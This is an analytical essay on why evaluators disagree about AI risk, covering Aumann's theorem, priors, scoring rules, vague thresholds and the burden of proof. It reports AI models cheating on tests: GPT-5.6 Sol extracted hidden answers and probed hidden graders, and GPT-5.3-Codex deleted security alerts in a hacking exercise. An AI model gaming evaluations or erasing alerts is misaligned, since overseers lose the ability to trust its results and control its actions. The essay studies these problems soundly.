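The first two results push the auditor's and the scientist's probabilities further apart, even though both are updating correctly. After four tests, their probabilities nearly match. The auditor's odds remain about 42 times the scientist's throughout, because each result multiplies both by the same number. An onlooker who saw only the first two results might wrongly conclude that one of them was refusing to listen, or that the dispute wasn't really about evidence.

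### Aumann's theorem

Two reasonable people should not stay in this position, according to a well-known argument. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

Common knowledge requires that both people know the two probabilities, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people meet this condition if they announce their probabilities to each other and trust what they hear.

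Aumann illustrates the idea with two people and a coin whose bias neither knows. Both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

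It would be harder if neither knew how many times the other had tossed the coin. Three heads and a tail also lead to 2/3, so the number alone doesn't show whether it came from one toss or four. Each person might reasonably give more weight to their own tosses at first. Aumann's result implies that if they keep revising their probabilities and announcing the new ones, the numbers will eventually match.

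Merely knowing each other's probabilities isn't enough to guarantee agreement, as another of his examples shows. Take four equally likely scenarios, numbered 1 to 4, and a claim that is true in scenarios 1 and 4. The actual scenario is 1. An auditor's evidence tells her that the scenario is 1 or 2. (In scenarios 3 and 4, it would have told her that the scenario was 3 or 4.) A developer's evidence tells him only whether the scenario is 4, so he learns that it isn't. The auditor gives the claim a probability of 1/2, and the developer gives it 1/3.

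Each can work out the other's probability, but the developer can't be sure that the auditor knows his. As far as he knows, the scenario could be 3. In that case, she couldn't rule out scenario 4, where he would be certain of the claim. The probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, and they can differ. Suppose the developer now announces 1/3, which rules out scenario 4 for everyone. If the scenario were 3, the auditor's probability would drop to zero. Instead, she says 1/2 again, so the developer rules out scenario 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

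The proof takes only a few lines. Let A be the event, p the shared prior, and P the smallest set of scenarios that both people commonly know to contain the actual one. The first person's evidence divides P into separate pieces P_j. If it is common knowledge that her probability for A is q₁, it must be q₁ in every piece, so

$$p(A \cap P_j) = q_1\,p(P_j) \text{ for every } j \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(A \cap P) = q_1\,p(P)$$

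where the second equation comes from adding up the pieces. The same reasoning for the second person, whose probability is q₂, gives p(A ∩ P) = q₂ p(P). Both equations concern the same set and the same prior, so q₁ and q₂ are equal.

The theorem depends on several assumptions, and the most important is the shared prior. Cowen and Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain it as the condition that people would believe the same thing if they had the same information. The scientist and the auditor don't meet this condition. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions that the proof uses but the theorem doesn't state. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each revises it by the standard rule of probability. Agreement also depends on trust, because an auditor who suspects that a developer is understating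 its probability for commercial reasons has no reason to move towards the announced figure.

If a developer and an auditor have announced their probabilities to each other and still disagree, the theorem implies that they started from different priors, they don't trust each other's announcements, at least one of them thinks the other reasons badly, or some other assumption fails. It doesn't show that they are being unreasonable. The theorem also assumes that both are talking about the same event, so it gives no reason to expect agreement between people who mean different things by "dangerous" or who disagree about how much harm is acceptable.

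### Is a difference in priors factual or interpretive?

The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. If he was right, reasonable people's priors differ only because they have learned different things. Perhaps the auditor got to 30% by watching novices use an earlier model. Her "prior" would then include evidence that the scientist hasn't seen, and she could reduce the difference by sharing it.

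Aumann was less sure of Harsanyi's view. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions disagree strongly about probabilities, which might count against it, but he didn't think this was conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic biases. He also pointed out that trying to reconcile two people's probabilities makes sense if they are in effect exchanging information, but not if their priors are innately different.

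The difference could also be called interpretive. The scientist compares the model to written instructions, and the auditor compares it to a human tutor. They disagree about which past cases are relevant, and that choice is part of a frame rather than a fact one of them has overlooked. Values can also affect a prior, if someone states a high probability because they think it is prudent to assume the worst.

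The scientist and the auditor agree about what would prove them wrong. The scientist would accept the claim if most novices with the model completed the procedure in a supervised trial, and the auditor would give it up if hardly any did. Their verdicts would match once the facts were known, whatever those facts were, so their disagreement doesn't meet the definition of interpretive disagreement. By contrast, people who disagree about whether a doubling of novices' success is acceptable would still disagree after learning that the rate had doubled.

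A difference in priors is probably best treated as a third kind of disagreement, but only after setting aside differences that have another source. Evidence that one side hasn't shared is ordinary missing knowledge. If someone has raised a probability out of caution, they can state the probability and the caution separately. The two sides can also discuss whether a model is more like a book or a tutor, and may find evidence that bears on the comparison, such as how often users follow the model's corrections. If they still differ, they disagree about a fact even though they have the same information.

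This third kind, a difference in priors, shows that it is ambiguous to ask whether a dispute would survive "all the relevant facts". The phrase could mean all the facts that anyone now has, or all the facts there are. A difference in priors can persist among people who share every fact now known, even if the full facts would resolve it. For someone who has to decide about a release next week, the facts now known are what matter, because there may be no time for another trial. The scientist and the auditor may then be as stuck as people who disagree about values, although new evidence could still move them.

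They might also disagree about whether the likelihood ratio is 5. The auditor may think that a model without the capability would rarely pass the test, while the scientist thinks it would often pass by luck. In Aumann's framework, this is another difference in priors, because a full description of the world includes how each person's evidence comes about. In practice it may be the easier difference to settle, because testers can run the test on models whose abilities they already know.

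### The objection that facts and values are entangled

All of this assumes that people can separate facts from interpretations, but critics argue that interpretations determine which facts people have. *Operationalizing ambiguity in sustainability science*, which reviews work on social and ecological systems, reports the view that any expertise depends on choices about what the system is and how it could be improved. Every description leaves something out, and there is no neutral rule for choosing what to omit.

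The researchers in the laboratory trial chose to study novices, so what a trained technician would gain from a model now looks like a simple gap in knowledge. That choice was reasonable, but a different one would have left a different gap. Someone who thinks technicians are the main danger could fairly say that the facts favoured one way of framing the risk from the start.

Conversely, missing facts can lead people to adopt different frames. When nobody knows how much technicians gain, one person may focus on novices, because there are data on them, and another on technicians, because the danger there is unknown. *Analysing the cascades of uncertainty in flood defence projects* (van den Hoek, Brugnach and colleagues, 2014) studies how "not knowing enough" is related to "knowing differently", and observes that most policy work still treats uncertainties as separate issues.

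Johansen and Rausand add that people may present a conflict of values as a dispute about the quality of factual statements. An auditor who thinks that nobody should release such models at all might spend a whole review criticising the sample size. Even if the criticism is correct, it may not be the reason the auditor opposes release, and then a larger sample would not change the auditor's mind. They also warn that an early choice between interpretations can carry through an analysis unnoticed. The final statement may look clear only because the analysts discarded the other readings earlier.

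These points are a serious problem for labeling a whole dispute "factual" or "interpretive", but less of a problem for labeling one claim at a time. For example, it is a factual claim that four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks. The researchers' priorities explain why they counted these tasks, but someone with the opposite priorities who checked the count would get the same number. It is a separate claim that these are the right tasks to worry about, and checking the count can't settle it.

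The hardest cases are claims whose wording contains a judgement. Anthropic's figure for Claude 2's harmful responses is an example, because two people with different ideas of harm might count different responses. Once they agree on a written rule for what is harmful, they can check how many responses fit it, and any remaining argument about the rule is about words or values. They may not be able to write a rule that covers every response, in which case some of the count will still depend on judgement.

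Sorting claims into fact and interpretation also doesn't fully answer the critics. Someone has to decide which claims to list, and that decision reflects a frame. If nobody in a review thinks of technicians, the list will have no claims about them, and the two sides may agree on every item while a third party thinks they have missed the main danger. Sorting can show two people where they disagree on a given claim, but it can't assure them that they have considered the claims that matter. This is a reason to let people with other frames add to the list.

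## How can scoring rules and threshold wording reverse a verdict?

A written rule lets people check a count, but someone has to choose the rule, and a different choice can change the result a great deal. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and calculated three estimates of its ability from the same runs. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest.

### Three scores from one set of runs

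METR expresses ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task would take a person. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve on which the success rate falls as tasks get longer, of roughly this form:

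$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was hard to calculate because the model often cheated. METR counts it as cheating to exploit bugs in the test environment or use strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests that METR used to mark its work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same supporting software. The horizon estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

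| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore either behind Mythos Preview or far ahead of it, depending on the scoring rule.

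METR's usual scoring rule counts cheating as failure, so a model that could have solved a task properly but took a shortcut gets the same score as one that couldn't solve it. The score therefore reflects both ability and willingness to follow instructions. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get a passing mark by any means, including shortcuts that may not exist outside the test.

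Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining runs are representative. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers models from several developers, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Discarding such runs is therefore likely to remove hard tasks more often than easy ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks.

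Small changes in the scores can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model completes 95% of one-hour tasks. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in four, cheats in four and fails in two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if testers discard the cheating runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Fitting the curve to the two task lengths gives horizons of about 11, 38 and 189 hours, so doubling the success rate on the long tasks lengthens the horizon more than sixteenfold. Under the second and third rules, the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, so testers have to extend the curve beyond their data to estimate where it would reach 50%.

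METR had the same difficulty. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and it doesn't consider its estimates reliable in that range. The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 16 hours, but its interval extends to 40 hours. That estimate is also too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, would not fully automate AI research, and did not meet the highest threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. Someone who relied on the time horizon alone could have defended a much more alarming verdict by choosing the third rule. METR also acknowledged that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions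 about risk that depended on non-public information, though it said it had changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

### Shortcuts and retries in hacking tests

Testers can turn part of this disagreement into a factual question by fixing the bugs and running the tasks again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two hacking exercises where rerunning the task gave opposite results. In one, the model had to break into a machine without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, found a key in a log, used the key to delete the alerts, and reached its target. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model tried similar tricks and failed. In the other, the model was supposed to find a weakness in a server's encryption but instead recovered the password from a logging service. After the fix, it found the intended weakness.

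The first shortcut had hidden an inability to do the exercise as designed, while the second had hidden an ability, so a single rule for all shortcuts would have misjudged one of them. Rerunning the exercises does not settle whether finding the shortcut should itself count as a skill. OpenAI called both shortcuts realistic but unintended techniques. Exploiting the test environment avoids the task in a programming test, but in a hacking test it is close to the ability that testers want to measure.

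The number of attempts allowed can also affect the verdict. OpenAI counted each exercise in this set as a pass if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 exercises. Under this rule, a model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at an exercise has about an 81% chance of passing it. The rule is sensible if an attacker can keep trying, but it overstates the danger if one failed attempt would alert the defenders. For a different set of hacking tasks, OpenAI measured success on single attempts to see how consistent the model was.

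Evaluators can also count refusals as successes. OpenAI does this when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't lead it to underestimate the model. In the earlier example of 200 protocols, the score would be 87.5% under this rule, compared with 80% if the 15 refusals count as failures and 86% if they are excluded. The choice matters more when refusals are common. GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions on one biology test, so OpenAI's rule would raise its score by 30 percentage points compared with counting those answers as failures.

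All of these rules still reduce each run to a pass or a fail. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes or fails. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. Without that distinction, two models that each give harmful answers to 2% of prompts get the same score, even if one produces insults and the other instructions for a weapon.

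### What counts as "significant"?

A score leads to a decision only when someone compares it with a threshold, and many thresholds are vague. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that the cyber thresholds published by AI companies often used words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without clearly defining them. They worry that companies could shift the meaning as models improve.

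A few companies have set numerical thresholds. The developer Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in what it costs a malicious expert to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold of more than a twofold time saving on important hacking tasks, which OpenAI later removed. Suppose a model cuts the time an expert needs to find a new flaw from ten days to four, and the cost falls in proportion. The model would exceed OpenAI's old threshold but fall well short of Magic's. Under Microsoft's wording, "meaningful uplift", evaluators could reach either verdict. A numerical threshold isn't necessarily better, because it may measure the wrong thing, while vague wording leaves room for evidence that nobody foresaw.

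Thresholds also need a baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon's cyber threshold compares it with other publicly available research and tools. If each new model raises attackers' success rate by 20% over the last one, a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will see a 20% increase each time, even though the rate more than doubles after four models. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons with existing AI can gradually normalise an intolerable risk. The argument for such comparisons is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

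Two companies can even reach different verdicts without disagreeing about any word, because their policies cover different things. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare two models from April 2026 that faced a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two thresholds, and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the stronger result triggered nothing under that policy. (This doesn't mean that Anthropic took no precautions, only that its policy didn't require them.)

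### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and both use the word "significantly". The higher one concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it significantly helps threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors but had not crossed the higher threshold.

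The two statements can both be true because the threshold requires help towards a particular scale of harm. A model might save an expert team months of work on a known pathogen without enabling the team to make anything worse than COVID-19. However, the wording doesn't specify how much of the work towards such a weapon a model must help with. If a team had six difficult steps to complete and a model greatly helped with two, one reader could call this significant help, while another could reply that the other four steps would still stop the team.

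Anthropic had encountered this problem in April with Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic accepted that, on a very literal reading of the threshold, Opus 4.7 and many existing models already gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading didn't match the risks its policy focuses on. It said it would probably revise the wording.

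Anthropic has a reasonable case for reading the threshold by its purpose, since a threshold that nearly every model crosses can't distinguish the models that need stronger safeguards. But outsiders can't check the verdict from the published wording alone, because they also need to know which risks Anthropic had in mind. Its current policy doesn't specify which test results would indicate that a model has crossed the threshold either. It requires a compelling argument that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, so the verdict again depends on what "significant" means.

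### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A disagreement about wording can have legal consequences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards in case the model was misaligned, meaning that it might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, and that OpenAI broke the law by not putting them in place.

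OpenAI wrote in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had intended to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It did not believe the model had the required autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

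The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked this autonomy, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that thezvi and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion, though the article presents the Midas Project's side of the dispute.

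The two readings give different answers only if the model lacks long-range autonomy:

| Does the framework require the safeguards? | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's reading | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's reading | Yes | No |

If the model had long-range autonomy, OpenAI needed the safeguards on either reading, and nobody would have to settle what the words mean. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for such autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. Its published evidence is mixed. OpenAI thought the hacking exercises suggested improved long-horizon autonomy, and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular separately tested the model on multi-stage cyber operations, it solved none of the challenges.

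*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added the word "probably". This supports the Midas Project's claim that its reading was the natural one. The "probably" also gives OpenAI some support, since it shows that a careful reader with no stake in the dispute was not certain.

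A published commitment is of little use if the company that made it can narrow it on the day it takes effect, even though OpenAI knows best what it meant to promise. No regulator has publicly settled the matter, and the California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that experts questioned the same safeguards again in July. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

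### Level and rate in automated research

Companies also differ over what a threshold should measure. For automated AI research, Anthropic's threshold is based on the rate of progress and is met when the pace of its research and development doubles. OpenAI's High threshold is based on how much useful help researchers have. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes it as an impact equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

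In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. According to ratings by Anthropic's own models, the share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets this as an increase in level but not in rate.

The share and the pace can come apart in both directions. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time, Claude did that work instantly, and everything else took as long as before. Research would then go faster by a factor of

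$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

which is well short of a doubling. But Claude may also speed up the work that people lead, so the true factor could be higher, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic was about 1.9. Claude's share could also rise while models improved no faster than before, for example because researchers were waiting for computing power. Even then, the automation might be preventing a slowdown, so a steady pace wouldn't show that it had no effect.

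Someone who fears that AI progress will become too fast to manage should mainly care about the pace, but anyone who fears that people will lose the ability to oversee research has reason to worry about the 26% even if the pace stays constant.

### Can developers share a threshold?

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that all companies would share, together with a common way of measuring them. For automated research, they choose the rate. Evaluators would measure AI progress, establish its trend, and check whether a new model breaks the trend. For misuse, they start from expected harm, which they calculate separately for each type of attack:

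$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. For example, 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate and $1 million of harm each would cause $20 million of expected harm. If a model raised the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, the total would be $36 million, so the model would add $16 million. Anterola and colleagues add up these differences across all types of attack, then multiply by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model.

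The central estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm per year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure taken from SB 53, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. These results depend on inputs that vary widely in quality.

| Input | Value | Basis |
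|---|---|---|
| Current cybercrime harm | $500 billion a year | Victim surveys and security spending; 90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Ability to complete an attack | 6 of 10 attempts | Tests on a simulated network |
| Division of harm among types of attack | Most from simple, common attacks | Authors' judgement, fitted to the $500 billion total |
| Effect of restricting access | Varies by type of release | Authors' judgement |
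| Benefit of AI to defenders | Zero | Simplifying assumption |
| Acceptable harm | $1 billion a year | Borrowed from a law about single incidents |

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and treat the dollar figures as illustrations. They make a strong claim only about public access, where the estimate is far above $1 billion. Even if current cybercrime harm were $100 billion, the estimated added harm would be about $13.6 billion. Even if defensive AI cancelled all the harm from simple attacks, about $18 billion would remain in the central case. The estimate for access restricted to vetted users is much less reliable because it depends on how well the vetting works, which nobody has measured in a form the model can use.

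For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, from choosing an agent to releasing it and avoiding detection. Most existing tests concern the early stages, where people mainly need information. There is no agreed way to test how much AI helps with preparing and delivering a weapon, so two analysts could accept every available result and still put very different probabilities into the formula.

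The proposed cyber threshold doesn't depend on the harm estimate. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with fixed supporting software and a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold in April 2026. The rule avoids words like "significant", and an outside auditor could check it.

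To keep a model from crossing the threshold through one lucky attempt, Anterola and colleagues require the lower limit of a standard confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to put the lower limit above zero. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time therefore has about a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, but that number also determines how likely a model with a low success rate is to avoid triggering the safeguards.

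## How do values and the burden of proof change the conclusion?

When evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance, they trade the risk of omitting needed safeguards against the risk of requiring unnecessary ones. If a model with a 5% success rate has a 40% chance of triggering safeguards, people will find that chance too low or too high depending on whether they think such a model needs them. Even people who agree on how likely a model is to be dangerous can disagree about safeguards if they disagree about which mistake would be worse.

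### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job and evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. He thought the strength of evidence they need depends on how morally serious a mistake would be. People should be very sure before they accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but they can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

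Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He thought it would be even more interesting to learn whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

The argument doesn't allow people to believe whatever they want to be true. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, follows Carl Hempel, the philosopher who coined the term "inductive risk", in holding that values affect whether the evidence for a hypothesis is sufficient, but not whether it supports the hypothesis. For the model that failed all 20 break-ins, the upper bound on its success rate is 14% regardless of anyone's views on hacking, but values matter in deciding whether 14% is low enough to call the model safe.

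Douglas also accepts that scientists can sometimes ignore the consequences of error, either because they are almost certain to be right or because a mistake would affect nobody outside their field. Her example of the second case is research on beams of atoms. Dangerous-capability evaluations rarely fit either exception.

### When are safeguards worth their cost?

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) explains the Bayes criterion, a standard rule for such decisions, with the example of a skater who isn't sure that the ice on a lake will hold. The skater multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the higher total. If the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the skater should try the ice.

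The same method works for safeguards. Suppose a model is either dangerous or not, and its developer must choose whether to add a particular set of safeguards. The table shows how much worse each choice is than the best choice the developer could have made.

| | Model is dangerous | Model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 0 | C |
| Don't add safeguards | M | 0 |

C is the cost of a false alarm, such as refusing legitimate questions from biologists. M is the cost of a miss, which is the harm the safeguards would have prevented minus what they would have cost. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost is (1 − p)C with safeguards and pM without them. Safeguards are therefore warranted when

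$$pM > (1-p)\,C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that p is 5%. Ana thinks a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, and she wants safeguards. Ben thinks it would be four times as bad, so his threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and he doesn't. New evidence would end their disagreement only if it moved p below 1% or above 20%.

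Their disagreement is hard to classify. They would reach the same verdict if they knew for certain whether the model was dangerous, so the disagreement isn't interpretive by the test of full knowledge. But they already agree on all the evidence and on the probability that the model is dangerous, and they reach different conclusions only because their values differ.

A cost ratio can also hide factual disagreements. Suppose safeguards cost one unit and a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. If the safeguards prevented all of that harm, M would be 99, which is Ana's figure. If they prevented only a tenth of it, M would be 9 and the threshold would rise to 10%, so Ana would no longer want them at 5%. She could change her mind after learning how well the safeguards work, without changing her values.

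The rule also simplifies the choice, because danger comes in degrees and developers have more than two options, each with its own C and M. Someone might reasonably want extra monitoring once the probability of danger passes 1% but want to withhold the model only when it passes 20%.

It also requires a probability, and Jeffrey notes that many statisticians of his time thought that in many cases nobody could justify one. An alternative is the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, the worst outcome is C with safeguards and M without them, so the rule favours safeguards whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm, however unlikely the miss. Under this rule, Ben would want safeguards too. Jeffrey calls the rule a counsel of "extreme conservatism or pessimism", and a developer who followed it would add safeguards to almost every model.

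### Two burdens of proof

Developers rarely publish values for p, C and M. Their policies more often contain a burden of proof, a rule for what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the evidence puts a measure of a model's capability within an interval, and safeguards apply above a threshold.

| Position of the interval | Dangerous until danger is ruled out | Safe until danger is shown |
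|---|---|---|
| Entirely below the threshold | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| Includes the threshold | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| Entirely above the threshold | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The burden of proof matters only in the middle row. Someone who treats a model as dangerous until danger is ruled out looks at the upper end of the interval, while someone who treats it as safe until danger is shown looks at the lower end. In the dispute over Mythos 5.2, thezvi relied on the upper end in arguing that nobody could confidently put the speed-up of AI research below the threshold of 2. Someone who put the burden on showing danger would have replied that nobody could confidently put it above 2 either.

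The width of the interval depends on how confident people want to be. For the model that failed all 20 break-in attempts, the upper bound is 13.9% at 95% confidence and 7.7% at 80%. If safeguards were required above a 10% success rate, the model would need them at 95% confidence but not at 80%. The conventional level is 95%, but there is "nothing sacred" about the levels in common use, according to a 1951 statistics textbook that Rudner quotes.

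The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer has reason to do. With the same 10% threshold, a developer that must rule out danger at 95% confidence needs the model to fail 29 attempts in a row. If the burden is on showing danger, a single attempt can never trigger the safeguards, because even a success would put the lower bound on the success rate at just 5%. Having to rule out danger gives developers a reason to run more attempts but not to improve elicitation, since a badly prompted model can easily fail 29 times.

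One good reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the best access to the evidence and a commercial interest in a reassuring result. Another is that they can remove unnecessary safeguards later, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack. The main objection is that no number of failed attempts brings the upper bound on a model's success rate to zero, so developers required to rule out all danger would need safeguards on every model. Anyone who favours this burden must therefore say how low a risk is low enough, which depends on the same trade-off as Ana and Ben's dispute.

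### Precautionary classifications

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which aim to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and harder to steal. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's previous model hadn't required these protections, but that the company saw an increasing risk of its next models reaching the threshold that would require them. Anthropic called the decision "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed that threshold. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

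OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology. A system meets that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but had chosen to be cautious. On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical.

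The companies took these precautions without claiming to have shown that the models were dangerous. A developer that acts whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1% will give a model the same classification at 2% as at 90%. So the High rating of July 2025 is not proof that the system could help novices make weapons, but the lack of such proof doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards may be the same, but other commitments may apply only once a model has reached the threshold. The commenter wondered whether the provisional wording meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier promise.

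A developer can also apply different burdens of proof to different capabilities of the same model. OpenAI had no robust test of GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity or long-range autonomy capabilities. It rated the model High for cybersecurity as a precaution, but for autonomy it relied on its belief that the model fell short. The Midas Project in effect wanted OpenAI to apply the cautious standard to both. The difference might have been justified if, for example, OpenAI's substitute tests gave stronger evidence about autonomy than about hacking.

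Precaution is also easier when the developer gives up less. A developer with ASL-3 protections can still sell its model, so C is fairly small. If a threshold required the developer to withhold the model, C would be much larger, and the same company might reasonably want stronger evidence before acting. Its caution in May 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how it would act at a threshold where C is larger.

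### The significance test in OpenAI's GPT-4 study

A significance test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is an effect, since researchers assume there is none until the data are sufficiently unlikely on that assumption. In January 2024, OpenAI published an early study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. Fifty biology experts and 50 students completed written tasks. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored on average 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift and reported that the differences were not statistically significant.

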